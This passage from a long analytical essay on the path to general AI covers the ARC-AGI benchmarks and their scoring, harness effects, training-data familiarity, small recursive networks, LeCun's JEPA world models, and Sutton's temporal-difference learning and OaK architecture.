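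People who think a simple algorithm remains undiscovered can point out that Claude had almost certainly read about Stepanov's method, that an expert chose the direction, and that Lean could catch every mistake. The result therefore doesn't test whether a model could develop a subject that is missing from its training. But most mathematicians also spend their careers extending existing concepts, with help from colleagues and from referees who catch mistakes. If doing this doesn't show general intelligence, very few people have shown it in their work. The proof is also hard to reconcile with the idea that such systems can only fill gaps between examples, unless Alpöge supplied far more of it than he says.

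The natural sciences have no equivalent of Lean, and tracing an idea is even harder there. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen then told the New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. Laboratory tests can show whether the enzymes work, but determining how much of the discovery was Claude's would require a full record of what the researchers told the model and when.

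## The ARC-AGI tests: measuring how efficiently a system learns

Nobody has a full list of what a model was trained on, so it is hard to tell how much of a discovery is its own. Testers can reduce this problem by inventing puzzles and keeping them private. The best-known puzzles of this kind are the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI, which François Chollet released in 2019 while working at Google. Language models scored near zero on them for years, and people who doubted that scaling would lead to AGI often cited those scores. But by September 2026 models had scored above 90% on all three versions of the test, although only one model had done so on the newest version, and only in one of two official setups.

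### Chollet's definition

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns priors and experience into skill at new tasks. Priors are what the system brings to a task, and experience is what it learns from while working on it. A chess program can become very strong if its engineers build in enough knowledge or let it play enough games, so its strength doesn't show how efficiently it learns.

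He also gave a formula. Without its average over different possible courses of training, it is roughly

I = average over tasks of [ w · GD / (P + E) ]

where w reflects the value of reaching a required level of skill at the task. The other terms are fractions of the shortest program that reaches that level. GD, the generalisation difficulty, is the part that the best short explanation of the training examples leaves out. P is the part the system already had, and E is the part it gained from experience.

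Suppose the shortest solution is 100 bits long and the examples supply 40 of them, so GD is 0.6. One learner starts with 20 of the other 60 bits, so its P + E is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, and GD / (P + E) is 1. A second learner starts with all 60, so its P + E is 1 and the result is 0.6. Both solve the task, but the first had to work out the remaining 40 bits itself.

These lengths are Kolmogorov complexities, so nobody can calculate I exactly. The Legg–Hutter measure has the same problem. ARC-AGI is a practical substitute. Each task is meant to be new, gives the system little experience to learn from, and requires only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as that objects persist and that some things act on purpose.

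*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to this kind of efficiency, but accepts that it is one sign of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a more practical worry, that the test may measure aptitude at only one class of puzzle. This matters because a general learning algorithm needs breadth as well as sample efficiency, and the formula measures breadth only if its tasks are varied.

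### One puzzle and one game

Tasks in the first two versions show a few pairs of coloured grids, all made by the same hidden rule, which the solver has to apply to a new grid. In an invented example, the first pair's input has a blue shape of six cells and a red shape of two, floating on a black background. The output has only the blue shape, resting on the bottom row. The rule could be to keep either the largest shape or the blue shape and move it to the bottom. In the second pair, the red shape is larger and the output keeps it, which eliminates the rule about blue.

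The test grid has a green shape of nine cells and two smaller shapes. Neither green nor three shapes at once has appeared before, so the solver needs a rule general enough to cover both. Every cell of the answer has to be right. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the newest version, reports that people take an average of about 30 seconds on a task from the first version and 300 seconds on one from the second.

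ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles with small games that have no instructions. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid in up to 16 colours, and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player first has to find out what the keys move, where that piece can go and what finishes a level, and then has to learn the rules for fighting and predict where the patrols will be. Later levels in these games combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

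The score for a level is

S = (h / a)²

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the system took, with a cap slightly above the human level. Thinking is free, and only actions in the game count. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. A score of 40% could therefore come from finishing the first three levels at the human rate, or from finishing all five with about 58% more actions than the baseline.

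### Scores from 2020 to 2026

The winner of the first ARC contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private tasks with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. According to ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, GPT-3 scored 0% that year and, despite an enormous increase in scale, GPT-4o, a later member of the GPT-4 family, scored 5% in 2024.

Two methods then raised the scores quickly. The first, test-time training, briefly trains a network on each puzzle's examples before it answers, and it reached 53.5% in the 2024 contest. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored higher by writing out long chains of reasoning. A forum post, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), gives o3's scores as 75% at $200 a task and 88% at more than $1,000. OpenAI had included some of the public ARC training puzzles in o3's training, so at least the format was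 not new to the model.

The ARC-AGI-3 paper reports that in March 2026, base language models, which answer without such reasoning, still did poorly on the first version of ARC-AGI. This is good evidence that scaling up next-token prediction is not enough on its own. But o3's success supports the broader version of the claim that the algorithm is already known, in which the algorithm includes reinforcement learning.

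ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025 with puzzles that combine several rules or apply them in sequence. The public versions of OpenAI's o3, released that April, scored at most about 3%. By December, ARC Prize listed a commercial model at 37.6% for $2.20 a task and a system that repeatedly refined its answers at 54% for $30 a task. The contest winner, which had to run on limited hardware, scored 24% for 20 cents a task. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

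The games briefly restored the gap between people and models. When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A system that finished only the first level of every five-level game, at the human rate, would have scored 6.7%, so the models were mostly failing before the games became difficult. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives the next scores as 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 then reached 30.2%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on the other.

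Systems that run on contest hardware are far behind. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) reports an official score of 16.53 on hidden games, under a nine-hour limit and without internet access.

### Two harnesses

A language model retains nothing from one call to the next unless the harness sends it back. Each frame of a game has 4,096 cells, so at one token per cell, about 250 frames would fill a million-token prompt. Because some games take more frames than that, every harness has to leave something out.

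ARC Prize's standard harness carries the model's notes from one move to the next but drops any reasoning that isn't in them. The provider adapter uses memory features built by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses the older parts of a long conversation, which OpenAI calls compaction.

OpenAI had complained about the standard setup in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company said it was puzzled that a model which had solved open problems in mathematics did so badly at simple games. With retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 7.8% to 38.3% with no change to its weights.

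Switching to the adapter raised Astra's score more than longer reasoning did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* compares Astra's 96.7% on the adapter with reasoning set to "none" to its 62.7% on the standard harness at maximum reasoning. At "none", Astra's weights still contain whatever its training taught it about solving problems, so it is not a base model. On the standard harness, Astra oddly scored higher at "none" (35.2%) than at "low" (17.5%). With no hidden reasoning, it may have put more of its working into the notes, where the harness could preserve it.

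TNW also points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Those figures come from different harnesses. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months, which is still a very large gain.

Whether the adapter's score should count depends on what the adapter contributes. A hand-built harness can contain the answer. In ARC Prize's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game with a Duke University harness, but stayed at 0% on another game that the harness's designers hadn't seen. The adapter, however, contains no strategy for the games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts settings that are available to every customer and weren't developed for the test.

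That seems right for a comparison with people, who also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. The standard harness is still better for comparing models from different companies. ARC Prize, however, thinks a future AGI should manage with visible notes alone.

The adapter result is also relevant to the dispute about learning with fixed weights. Nothing published suggests that Astra's weights change during a game, yet it accumulates rules over hundreds of moves and uses them on later levels. That is more than identifying a task it already knew, unless it had trained on very similar games. But people who finish one of these games typically take about eight minutes, so the test can't show whether a model could learn a subject that takes a student months.

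### What the comparison with people measures

ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The figure doesn't show that a typical person can finish them all. The foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public and considered only those that met the two-person threshold. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of the test as "easy for humans, hard for AI". The initial gap between people and AI was real, but designers had chosen the games partly because people could do them.

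The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle counts if an even number of people did. Because this leaves out people who gave up, the baseline on a hard level may come from two or three good players. Astra, at maximum effort on the adapter, took fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average.

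Small changes to the scoring rules can greatly change low scores. At launch, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The paper's April revision uses the median instead, and the same model scores 0.50%. The choice of baseline has little effect on a result like Astra's.

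The early scores may also have depended less on learning than they seemed to. A model receives each frame as a grid of numbers, whereas a person sees a picture. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, not planning, limits performance. The ARC-AGI-3 paper rejects this explanation because Opus 4.6, with the Duke harness, could solve a game through the same interface. But that harness let the model run Python code to pick out and transform parts of earlier frames, so it may have helped with perception.

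The score also leaves out cost. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game finished. Astra needed less experience with the games than people did but cost roughly 20 times as much. Prices can fall quickly, though. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro matched o3's 75% on the first version for about 49 cents a task, about 1/400 of what o3 had cost eleven months earlier. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC systems, finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ in cost by more than a thousandfold.

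### How much the models already knew

In Chollet's formula, the denominator is priors (P) plus experience. Counting actions measures only the experience gained by playing the test game. If a model has already trained on thousands of similar games, P is large, and a low action count shows much less intelligence than it would in a person who had never played one. P includes only information that helps to solve the task, so it excludes most of what a model reads. But outsiders can't tell how much of a game's solution Astra or Opus 5 already had.

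There are signs that this happened with the older versions. In ARC Prize's tests, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the standard ARC colours, but the prompt gave only numbers and didn't mention ARC. The foundation believes that leading models have trained on a dense sample of ARC-like tasks, deliberately or not. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, a new test puzzle may closely resemble one in the training data even if nobody leaked the private set.

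The private games in ARC-AGI-3 are deliberately different from the public ones, which makes it harder to train a model for the test, but developers can still invent similar games to train on. Opus 5 came out after the format was public, and Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, Witness, offers a partial check on whether such training explains its score. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, about the same as two other leading models, and its improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. On a puzzle with common mechanics, it wrote out the hidden rules before making a move. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning says this pattern is consistent with training on data from this genre of games, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

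This is one person's benchmark, and Opus 5 scored less than half as high as Astra on ARC-AGI-3, so Astra would have to be tested separately. The most informative experiment would be for a laboratory to train two copies of a model, one with puzzle games in its reinforcement learning and one without, and run both on the private set. If the copy trained without puzzle games did nearly as well, familiarity with such games would not explain the scores.

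### Recursive networks with a few million weights

Very small networks without broad knowledge can solve some ARC puzzles. In June 2025, Guan Wang and colleagues at the company Sapient Intelligence published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million weights, about 6,500 times fewer than GPT-3. It has two connected parts, one of which updates its state several times for each update of the other. The network repeats this whole process, starting each round from the previous result. It trained on about a thousand puzzles and many altered copies of them, with no text. ARC Prize measured its score at 32% on private ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 2% on ARC-AGI-2.

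Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, simplified the idea that October in a paper called *Less is More*. Her Tiny Recursive Model has a single two-layer network, f, with 7 million weights. It works on the puzzle x, its current answer y and a set of working numbers z:

z ← f(x, y, z), six times

y ← f(y, z), once

The first line revises the working and the second revises the answer. Three of these cycles make one improvement step, and the model takes up to 16 steps. It can use its two layers up to 336 times (7 × 3 × 16), which gives 672 layers of processing in sequence from very few weights. Unlike a language model, it can also feed its final numbers back to the first layer without turning them into tokens. She reported 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize later measured 40% and about 6% on private tasks.

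In its August 2025 analysis *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, ARC Prize examined whether HRM supports the idea that repeated refinement is a simple algorithm for reasoning and that large models waste most of their weights. It replaced HRM's two-part hierarchy with an ordinary transformer of similar size and got within about five points of the original score. The outer loop, in which the network goes back over its own answer, mattered much more, especially during training. So did the altered copies of the puzzles, made by rotating and reflecting grids and swapping colours.

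The analysis also found that little of what HRM learned from one puzzle helped it with others. When it trained only on the examples that came with the test puzzles, it still scored about 31% on public tasks, compared with 41% with all the training data. Training on those examples is fair, because every solver receives them. But HRM identifies each puzzle by a learned code, so it can't attempt a new puzzle until it has trained on that puzzle's examples. It is closer to a method for fitting each puzzle separately than to a system that gets better at puzzles in general.

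The Tiny Recursive Model's short training procedure has some breadth, since Jolicoeur-Martineau also used it for Sudoku and mazes. But each task needed its own trained network, and the best design for Sudoku, which had no attention, failed completely on mazes. All three tasks are puzzles with a fixed grid and one right answer. The altered copies also contain human knowledge, since somebody had to know that a rotated puzzle is still valid. On the evidence so far, these networks are narrow solvers. The loop, which lets a small network spend more computation on a harder problem, may carry over to other systems.

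An ordinary design can do even better on ARC-AGI-1. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer with 75 million weights, trained from scratch on ARC data. Training it and generating its answers took a little over four hours on one processor. By Cognizant's own account, it solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks, close to o3's 75% on private ones, but only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. Cognizant designed the network around ARC's two-dimensional grids, and nobody would expect it to write a letter or play tu93. A system can therefore score 76% on ARC-AGI-1 with almost no general ability. The score is stronger evidence of general ability when the model was neither built nor trained for ARC.

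### Chollet's view before and after

Chollet's 2019 paper recommended program synthesis, in which a system searches for a program that fits the examples. He considered language models a poor route to AGI and once said that OpenAI had set back progress by "five to 10 years". In *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, Afifi-Sabet (2026) connects this remark to the industry's overindulgence in such models. In the same article, published on 3 October 2026, a month after Astra's results, Afifi-Sabet argues that more advanced models don't mean the underlying architecture will lead to human-like intelligence.

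Chollet's position had moved by then. He called o3's score a breakthrough but insisted that o3 was not AGI. The ARC-AGI-3 paper, which lists him as the benchmark's designer, says that base models can only memorise and interpolate, but that reasoning models have some fluid intelligence, the ability to handle what is new. It adds that this ability depends on how well a model's training covered the subject and on having answers that a program can check. The ARC Prize post on Astra, which he reviewed before publication, calls the model a "step-function change" and meaningful progress toward generalisation, but says the foundation is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

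ARC Prize writes in the post that it had expected models to keep needing many more actions than people even after they could finish the games. It found instead that once a leading model works out a game's mechanics, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. This is some evidence against the view that GPT-style systems succeed only by brute force. Because the games require so little knowledge, the result also fits poorly with the April claim that these systems' reasoning is tied to knowledge of the subject, unless OpenAI had trained Astra on many similar games.

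Astra's notes partly support Chollet's original idea. The model invented a compact notation for each game, recording where objects were, what the controls did and which moves to make next. When it had a code interpreter, it wrote separate programs for the maze, the combat and the patrols in tu93, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. This looks like the search for programs that Chollet recommended in 2019, but it was done by a descendant of GPT-4, and he had not expected that kind of model to be a good place to look for it.

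Critics object that ARC Prize replaces each test as soon as a model beats it, so no result could count as success. The foundation answers that it is measuring the gap between AI and people, and needs new tests as that gap changes. This is reasonable as long as designers can find tasks that ordinary people learn quickly and the best models don't. Such tasks are becoming harder to find. The first version lasted five years before o3, the second took about 16 months to reach 90%, and the third lasted less than six months on the adapter.

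ARC-AGI-3's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize acknowledges that the real world is more complicated and open-ended. For its next tests, it is considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself. Such tests would come closer to measuring what Byrnes thinks language models can't do. They would also need a different human baseline, because few members of the public could produce an important new idea in a 90-minute session.

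## Proposed replacements: world models and learning from experience

Yann LeCun and Rich Sutton both think language models are the wrong foundation for general intelligence, and each has proposed an alternative. LeCun told an audience in Paris in September 2026 that language models were not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). Sutton calls them a "dead end" for superintelligence, according to The Tech's (2026) report on his May 2026 lecture at MIT.

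LeCun and Sutton each propose a design that supplies what they think is missing, which makes the claim that something is missing easier to check. LeCun thinks a machine should learn how the world works mainly by watching it, and then use that knowledge to plan. Sutton thinks a machine should learn by acting and seeing what happens, for as long as it runs.

### Predicting a summary of the scene

A language model can represent uncertainty about the next token by giving each of some 50,000 tokens its own probability. A video has too many possible next frames to list this way. A network that must output a single frame, and trains on squared error, does best by averaging the possibilities. If a car turns left half the time and right half the time, the network predicts a faint car on each road. Newer video generators avoid this blur by sampling one possible future at a time, but they still have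 to generate details such as the position of each leaf on a tree, which nobody can predict and a driver doesn't need to know.

LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) in 2022 to get around this. An encoder network turns the input into numbers, called its representation. A predictor network then predicts the representation of a missing or future part, so the encoder can omit details like the leaves and keep the car.

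Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a model of this kind at Meta on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid patches of each clip and minimised

L = | P(E(x), m) − E′(y) |

where x is the clip with patches hidden, m marks where they were, and y is the complete clip. E is the encoder, P is the predictor, and E′ is a second copy of the encoder. The bars mean adding up the absolute differences over the hidden patches. Both networks are transformers, the larger has about a billion weights, and gradient descent trains them. JEPA therefore changes what the network predicts and keeps most of the machinery behind GPT.

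The representation isn't always smaller than the image. V-JEPA 2 uses about 360,000 numbers to represent one frame from a robot's camera, while the frame has about 197,000. If predicting representations helps, it must be because the encoder puts useful information in a more convenient form.

### Stopping the encoder from cheating

A JEPA produces its own targets, while a language model's targets are fixed by its training text. This makes a JEPA prone to a failure researchers call collapse, in which the encoder gives every clip the same representation, say all zeros, and the predictor can reach a loss of 0 by outputting zeros, without having learned anything.

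V-JEPA 2 avoids collapse by computing the targets with E′, whose weights are a slowly moving average of E's. Gradient descent adjusts E to match the targets but can't adjust the targets directly. This works in practice, but theorists understand it poorly. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a procedure does not, in general, minimise any well-defined quantity. Other methods penalise collapse explicitly, but one needed a loss with seven terms, which made training unstable.

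Randall Balestriero and LeCun offered a simpler remedy in *LeJEPA* (2025). They require the representations of many different inputs to form a round cloud with a bell-curve distribution. The program picks random directions through the cloud, projects all the points onto each one, and penalizes the encoder according to how far their distribution is from a bell curve. If the encoder has collapsed, all the points land on the same spot and the penalty is large. They report stable training with networks of up to 1.8 billion weights, about 1% of GPT-3's size.

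Maes and colleagues used the same penalty in a small world model, meaning a model that predicts how a scene will change after an action. Its loss has two terms:

L = ‖predicted next representation − actual next representation‖² + λ × (distance from a bell curve)

Only λ needs tuning. The model has 15 million weights, trains in a few hours on one processor, and describes each frame with 192 numbers. It planned up to 48 times faster than a model that relied on a large pretrained image encoder, and was better at pushing a T-shaped block into place.

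However, it did worse on the easiest task, moving a dot between two rooms. The researchers suspect that a scene with so little variety can't fill a bell curve in all 192 dimensions. If so, the bell curve is an inductive bias that suits some worlds better than others, which counts slightly against it as part of a general method.

### A robot arm and a picture of the goal

To control a robot, Assran and colleagues froze V-JEPA 2's encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with a record of its movements. The new predictor takes the current representation and a proposed action and predicts what the camera will see next, in the form of a representation. A person specifies the task with a picture of the desired result. The planner then looks for the actions a₁ to a_T that minimise

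| P(z_now, a₁, …, a_T) − z_goal |

The system samples hundreds of random actions, keeps those whose predicted results are closest to the goal, samples more actions near those, and repeats. The arm then carries out the first action, the camera takes a new picture, and planning starts again. The weights stay fixed, and the system uses no reward.

The researchers tested V-JEPA 2 on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of 20 trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a robot model that learns by imitating demonstrations, succeeded in 15% and 10%. The researchers also adapted Cosmos, a video generator, to plan in the same way. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never completed either task. This supports LeCun's case against generating images,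 but it is only one comparison, and the team that ran it also built V-JEPA 2.

People also helped V-JEPA 2 with these tasks by giving it two extra pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of the object near its destination. The program switched between goals on a fixed schedule. The researchers had also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) found that the same planner failed every time without the extra pictures. The arm has to move away from its final position to fetch the cup. This makes the scene look less like the goal, so a planner that looks only a short way ahead rejects the move. The researchers added a second predictor that takes longer steps, and used its first predicted state as an intermediate goal for the original planner. Success rose to 70% with the cup and 60% with the box.

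For comparison, they tested π0.5-DROID, a robot model that combines vision, language and action and takes instructions in words. It scored 68% on the cup, level with the world model, and 36% on the box, where the world model did better. The world model used about 1/77 as much training data. The 50 trials per object consisted of ten arrangements repeated five times each, and the repeats had very consistent outcomes, so they provide less evidence than 50 different arrangements would.

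The newest version, *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, October 2026), gives each level of planning its own representation, and each level looks twice as far ahead per step as the one below. In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot reached its goal in 18% of trials with one level and 73% with three. When all the levels shared one representation, the success rate with three levels was only a little over half as high. A fourth level reduced success to 63%, and on the block-pushing task even the third level reduced it, probably because the recordings were too short to train that level properly.

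In the maze, the higher levels kept information about the robot's position and discarded information about its legs, although Zhang and colleagues did not specify which to keep. The legs move too fast to predict far ahead, so a network that has to predict far ahead does better without them. In the simulated manipulation tasks, where everything changed at a similar speed, the levels showed hardly any such separation. They also used the method on videos of real robots, with an extra term in the loss, but they only compared its plans with recordings and did not run them on a robot.

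### Whether errors pile up

LeCun has argued since at least 2023 that generating text token by token can't be made reliable. Suppose every token has a probability e of leaving the set of texts that could still become a correct answer. The chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01, this is 37% after 100 tokens and 0.004% after 1,000.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and permanent. But a model that writes out its reasoning can correct earlier mistakes. If it corrects 99% of them, only one token in 10,000 is a lasting error, and a 1,000-token answer is correct 90% of the time. LeCun could reply that e should count only uncorrected errors. The formula would then hold, but the argument gives no evidence that e is large, and training can reduce it. Models now write correct proofs far longer than 1,000 tokens, although a proof checker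 often catches their mistakes as they work.

Errors accumulate in world models too, because each prediction builds on the one before, and Assran and colleagues list this among V-JEPA 2's limitations. The robot limits the problem by taking a new picture after every move, and a language model does much the same when it runs its own code and reads the error message. So the argument is a good reason to give a system feedback from the world, but it offers little support for preferring representations to tokens.

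### How far JEPA has got

No JEPA system matches a leading language model in breadth. V-JEPA 2 can recognise actions in video, predict with moderate success what a cook will do one second later, and steer a robot arm. The researchers connected it to a language model so that it could answer questions about videos. No comparable JEPA system exists for law, programming or mathematics. Part of the gap may be due to scale, since the model for the maze started from an encoder with about five million weights. Lack of money is becoming a less convincing explanation, though, since LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026).

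JEPA does better on sample efficiency if only the 62 hours of robot data are counted. But it was first trained on a million hours of video, about 60 times LeCun's own estimate of the hours a four-year-old has been awake, and a four-year-old is much better at handling objects.

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* provides some evidence of extrapolation. Its model was trained on 25 maze layouts and tested on 20 new ones. On the longest routes, adding the second level raised the success rate from 44% to 83%. The layers that ignore the legs are a modest example of forming a concept, although the designers chose the timescales. None of these experiments shows cumulative learning, because the weights stop changing before the robot starts to act.

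The learning procedure in *LeWorldModel* is simple, with two networks and a two-term loss. LeCun's full plan combines several modules. LeCun (2023) describes an architecture in which a "configurator" sets up the other modules for each task. His 2022 paper also includes a memory, a module that proposes actions, and built-in costs that play a role like pain and hunger. Published JEPA systems cover perception and prediction fairly well. Their planners are standard search or optimisation methods, and the configurator is mostly an idea.

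If JEPA led to general intelligence, that would also count against part of the thesis that the algorithm remains undiscovered. JEPA trains transformers by gradient descent with a short loss function, so it belongs to the same broad family as GPT, and the missing piece would have been a different prediction target.

### Learning a guess from a later guess

LeCun once compared intelligence to a cake, with learning from observation as the cake itself and reinforcement learning as only the cherry on top. For Sutton, learning from reward is the main part. His best-known contribution is temporal-difference learning, which he set out in 1988. It lets a learner improve its predictions before it knows how things will turn out:

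V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

V(s) is the learner's estimate of the total future reward from situation s, s′ is the next situation, r is the reward on the way there, α sets the size of each update, and γ discounts later rewards. The term in brackets is the surprise, the difference between what the learner expected and what it expects one step later.

Suppose a program playing a board game estimates its chance of winning at 0.60. After one exchange of moves, its estimate for the new position is 0.80, and there is no reward yet. With α = 0.1 and γ = 1, the surprise is 0.20, so the estimate for the old position rises to 0.62. If the program then wins, for a reward of 1, its estimate for the later position rises from 0.80 to 0.82. The next time the same exchange occurs, the program updates the earlier position's estimate towards 0.82, raising it from 0.62 to 0.64. Over many games, the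 effect of the win spreads backwards to the moves that led to it.

The update is about as short as a learning rule can be, needs no teacher, and works while the learner is acting. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro at IBM used it to train a small network to play backgammon nearly as well as the best human players. In the same decade, neuroscientists found that some dopamine cells in monkeys fire in a pattern much like the surprise term, which suggests that part of the brain uses a similar rule.

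### One algorithm and three board games

AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind announced in 2017, is the best evidence for learning entirely from experience. It started with random play in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) and went on to beat the strongest existing program at each. The algorithm was nearly the same for all three games, but each game needed its own trained network.

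The network looks at a position and outputs a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the result. A tree search uses these to explore thousands of continuations, and the moves it tries most are usually better than the network's first guesses. Training minimises

L = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

where z is the final result of the game (1, 0 or −1) and π is the share of the search spent on each move. There is also a small penalty on large weights. Unlike temporal-difference learning, AlphaZero waits for the result before it corrects v. The second term is the cross-entropy that GPT-3 uses, with the search in place of human text as the teacher. The better network then makes the next search better.

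AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. It could do this because it had the rules, which let it simulate any move instantly and perfectly. At one hour per game, a single player would need about 5,000 years of nonstop play to get the same experience. Most skills have no such simulator. A program learning to predict how a patient will respond to a drug has to wait for the actual response.

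Self-play also gives AlphaZero an opponent of its own strength. Even when both sides play randomly, one sometimes wins, so the network has wins to learn from at the start of training. A model learning to prove theorems has no opponent at its own level to beat, which may be the main reason that reasoning models need pretraining and AlphaZero didn't.

DeepMind's MuZero, from 2019, needed less information about the rules. It learned its own model of what its moves would do, and mastered the same three board games and 57 Atari games. Like a JEPA, it predicts using internal numbers, without drawing the next screen. It still had to practise in the real game many millions of times.

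With DreamerV3, Danijar Hafner and colleagues covered a wider range of tasks. They used the same settings for more than 150, including robot control and finding diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples. Each task still needed a separately trained network, but no other system in this tradition has come as close to handling many kinds of tasks without being redesigned. DreamerV3 learns partly by reconstructing images, which LeCun considers a mistake.

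AlphaZero also formed concepts that people lacked. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues at DeepMind extracted patterns from its chess that were rare in human games and turned them into puzzles. Four grandmasters got better at these puzzles after studying AlphaZero's solutions.

But its method can fail badly in positions it hasn't practised. The same year, Tony Wang and colleagues reported that their program beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program that uses AlphaZero's approach, in more than 97% of games. Their program won by capturing a large ring of KataGo's stones that ordinary players would have seen was in danger. An amateur learned the strategy and beat KataGo too. Millions of games had evidently not taught KataGo a fully general rule for when a group of stones is safe from capture.

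### Networks that stop being able to learn

Sutton wants a system that never stops learning, but ordinary neural networks are bad at this. They suffer from catastrophic forgetting, and they can also become worse at learning anything new as they keep training on new tasks, which Sutton and his colleagues call loss of plasticity.

Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues at the University of Alberta showed this in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a network to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs, then two others, and so on for thousands of tasks. The network did not have to remember the old tasks. With one common setting, it got 89% right on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, about as well as a simple linear model.

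Part of the cause is that units in the network die. For example, a unit that computes max(0, 2x − 5) always outputs 0 if x stays between 0 and 1. Small changes to its weights make no difference, so gradient descent stops updating it. More units die as the network learns more tasks, and the weights also tend to grow, which slows learning. The researchers' remedy, continual backpropagation, occasionally resets a few of the least useful units to random values. With it, the network kept learning well over the whole sequence of tasks. Keeping the weights small also helped considerably, so the problem may not need a new algorithm.

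Language models mostly avoid the problem because developers shuffle their training text, so the mix of material stays about the same throughout training. But they may still be affected. Jacob Springer and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model with a billion weights did about 2% worse after fine-tuning if it had first trained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion. That resembles loss of plasticity, but nobody has shown that the cause is the same.

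### Sutton's OaK

OaK ("options and knowledge") is Sutton's plan for an agent that keeps learning throughout its life. An option is a way of behaving plus a rule for when to stop, such as walking until you reach the door. According to Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), every part of the agent learns continually, and every weight has its own step size, which the agent also learns.

In 1992, Sutton published an early method for adjusting each weight's step size. It increases the step size when recent corrections to the weight all point the same way, because the steps are then too small, and decreases it when the corrections keep changing direction. A weight that holds reliable old knowledge can then become nearly fixed while a weight for something new changes quickly, which should reduce forgetting.

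The more ambitious part is a cycle for building abstractions, which MIT CSAIL lists in five steps. A household robot could go through it as follows:

1. It creates a new feature, such as "the kettle is boiling".
2. It sets itself the problem of making that feature true.
3. It learns an option that solves the problem.
4. It learns a model of the result, for example that the option takes three minutes and leaves hot water.
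5. It plans with the model, so that making tea takes a few large steps instead of thousands of small movements.

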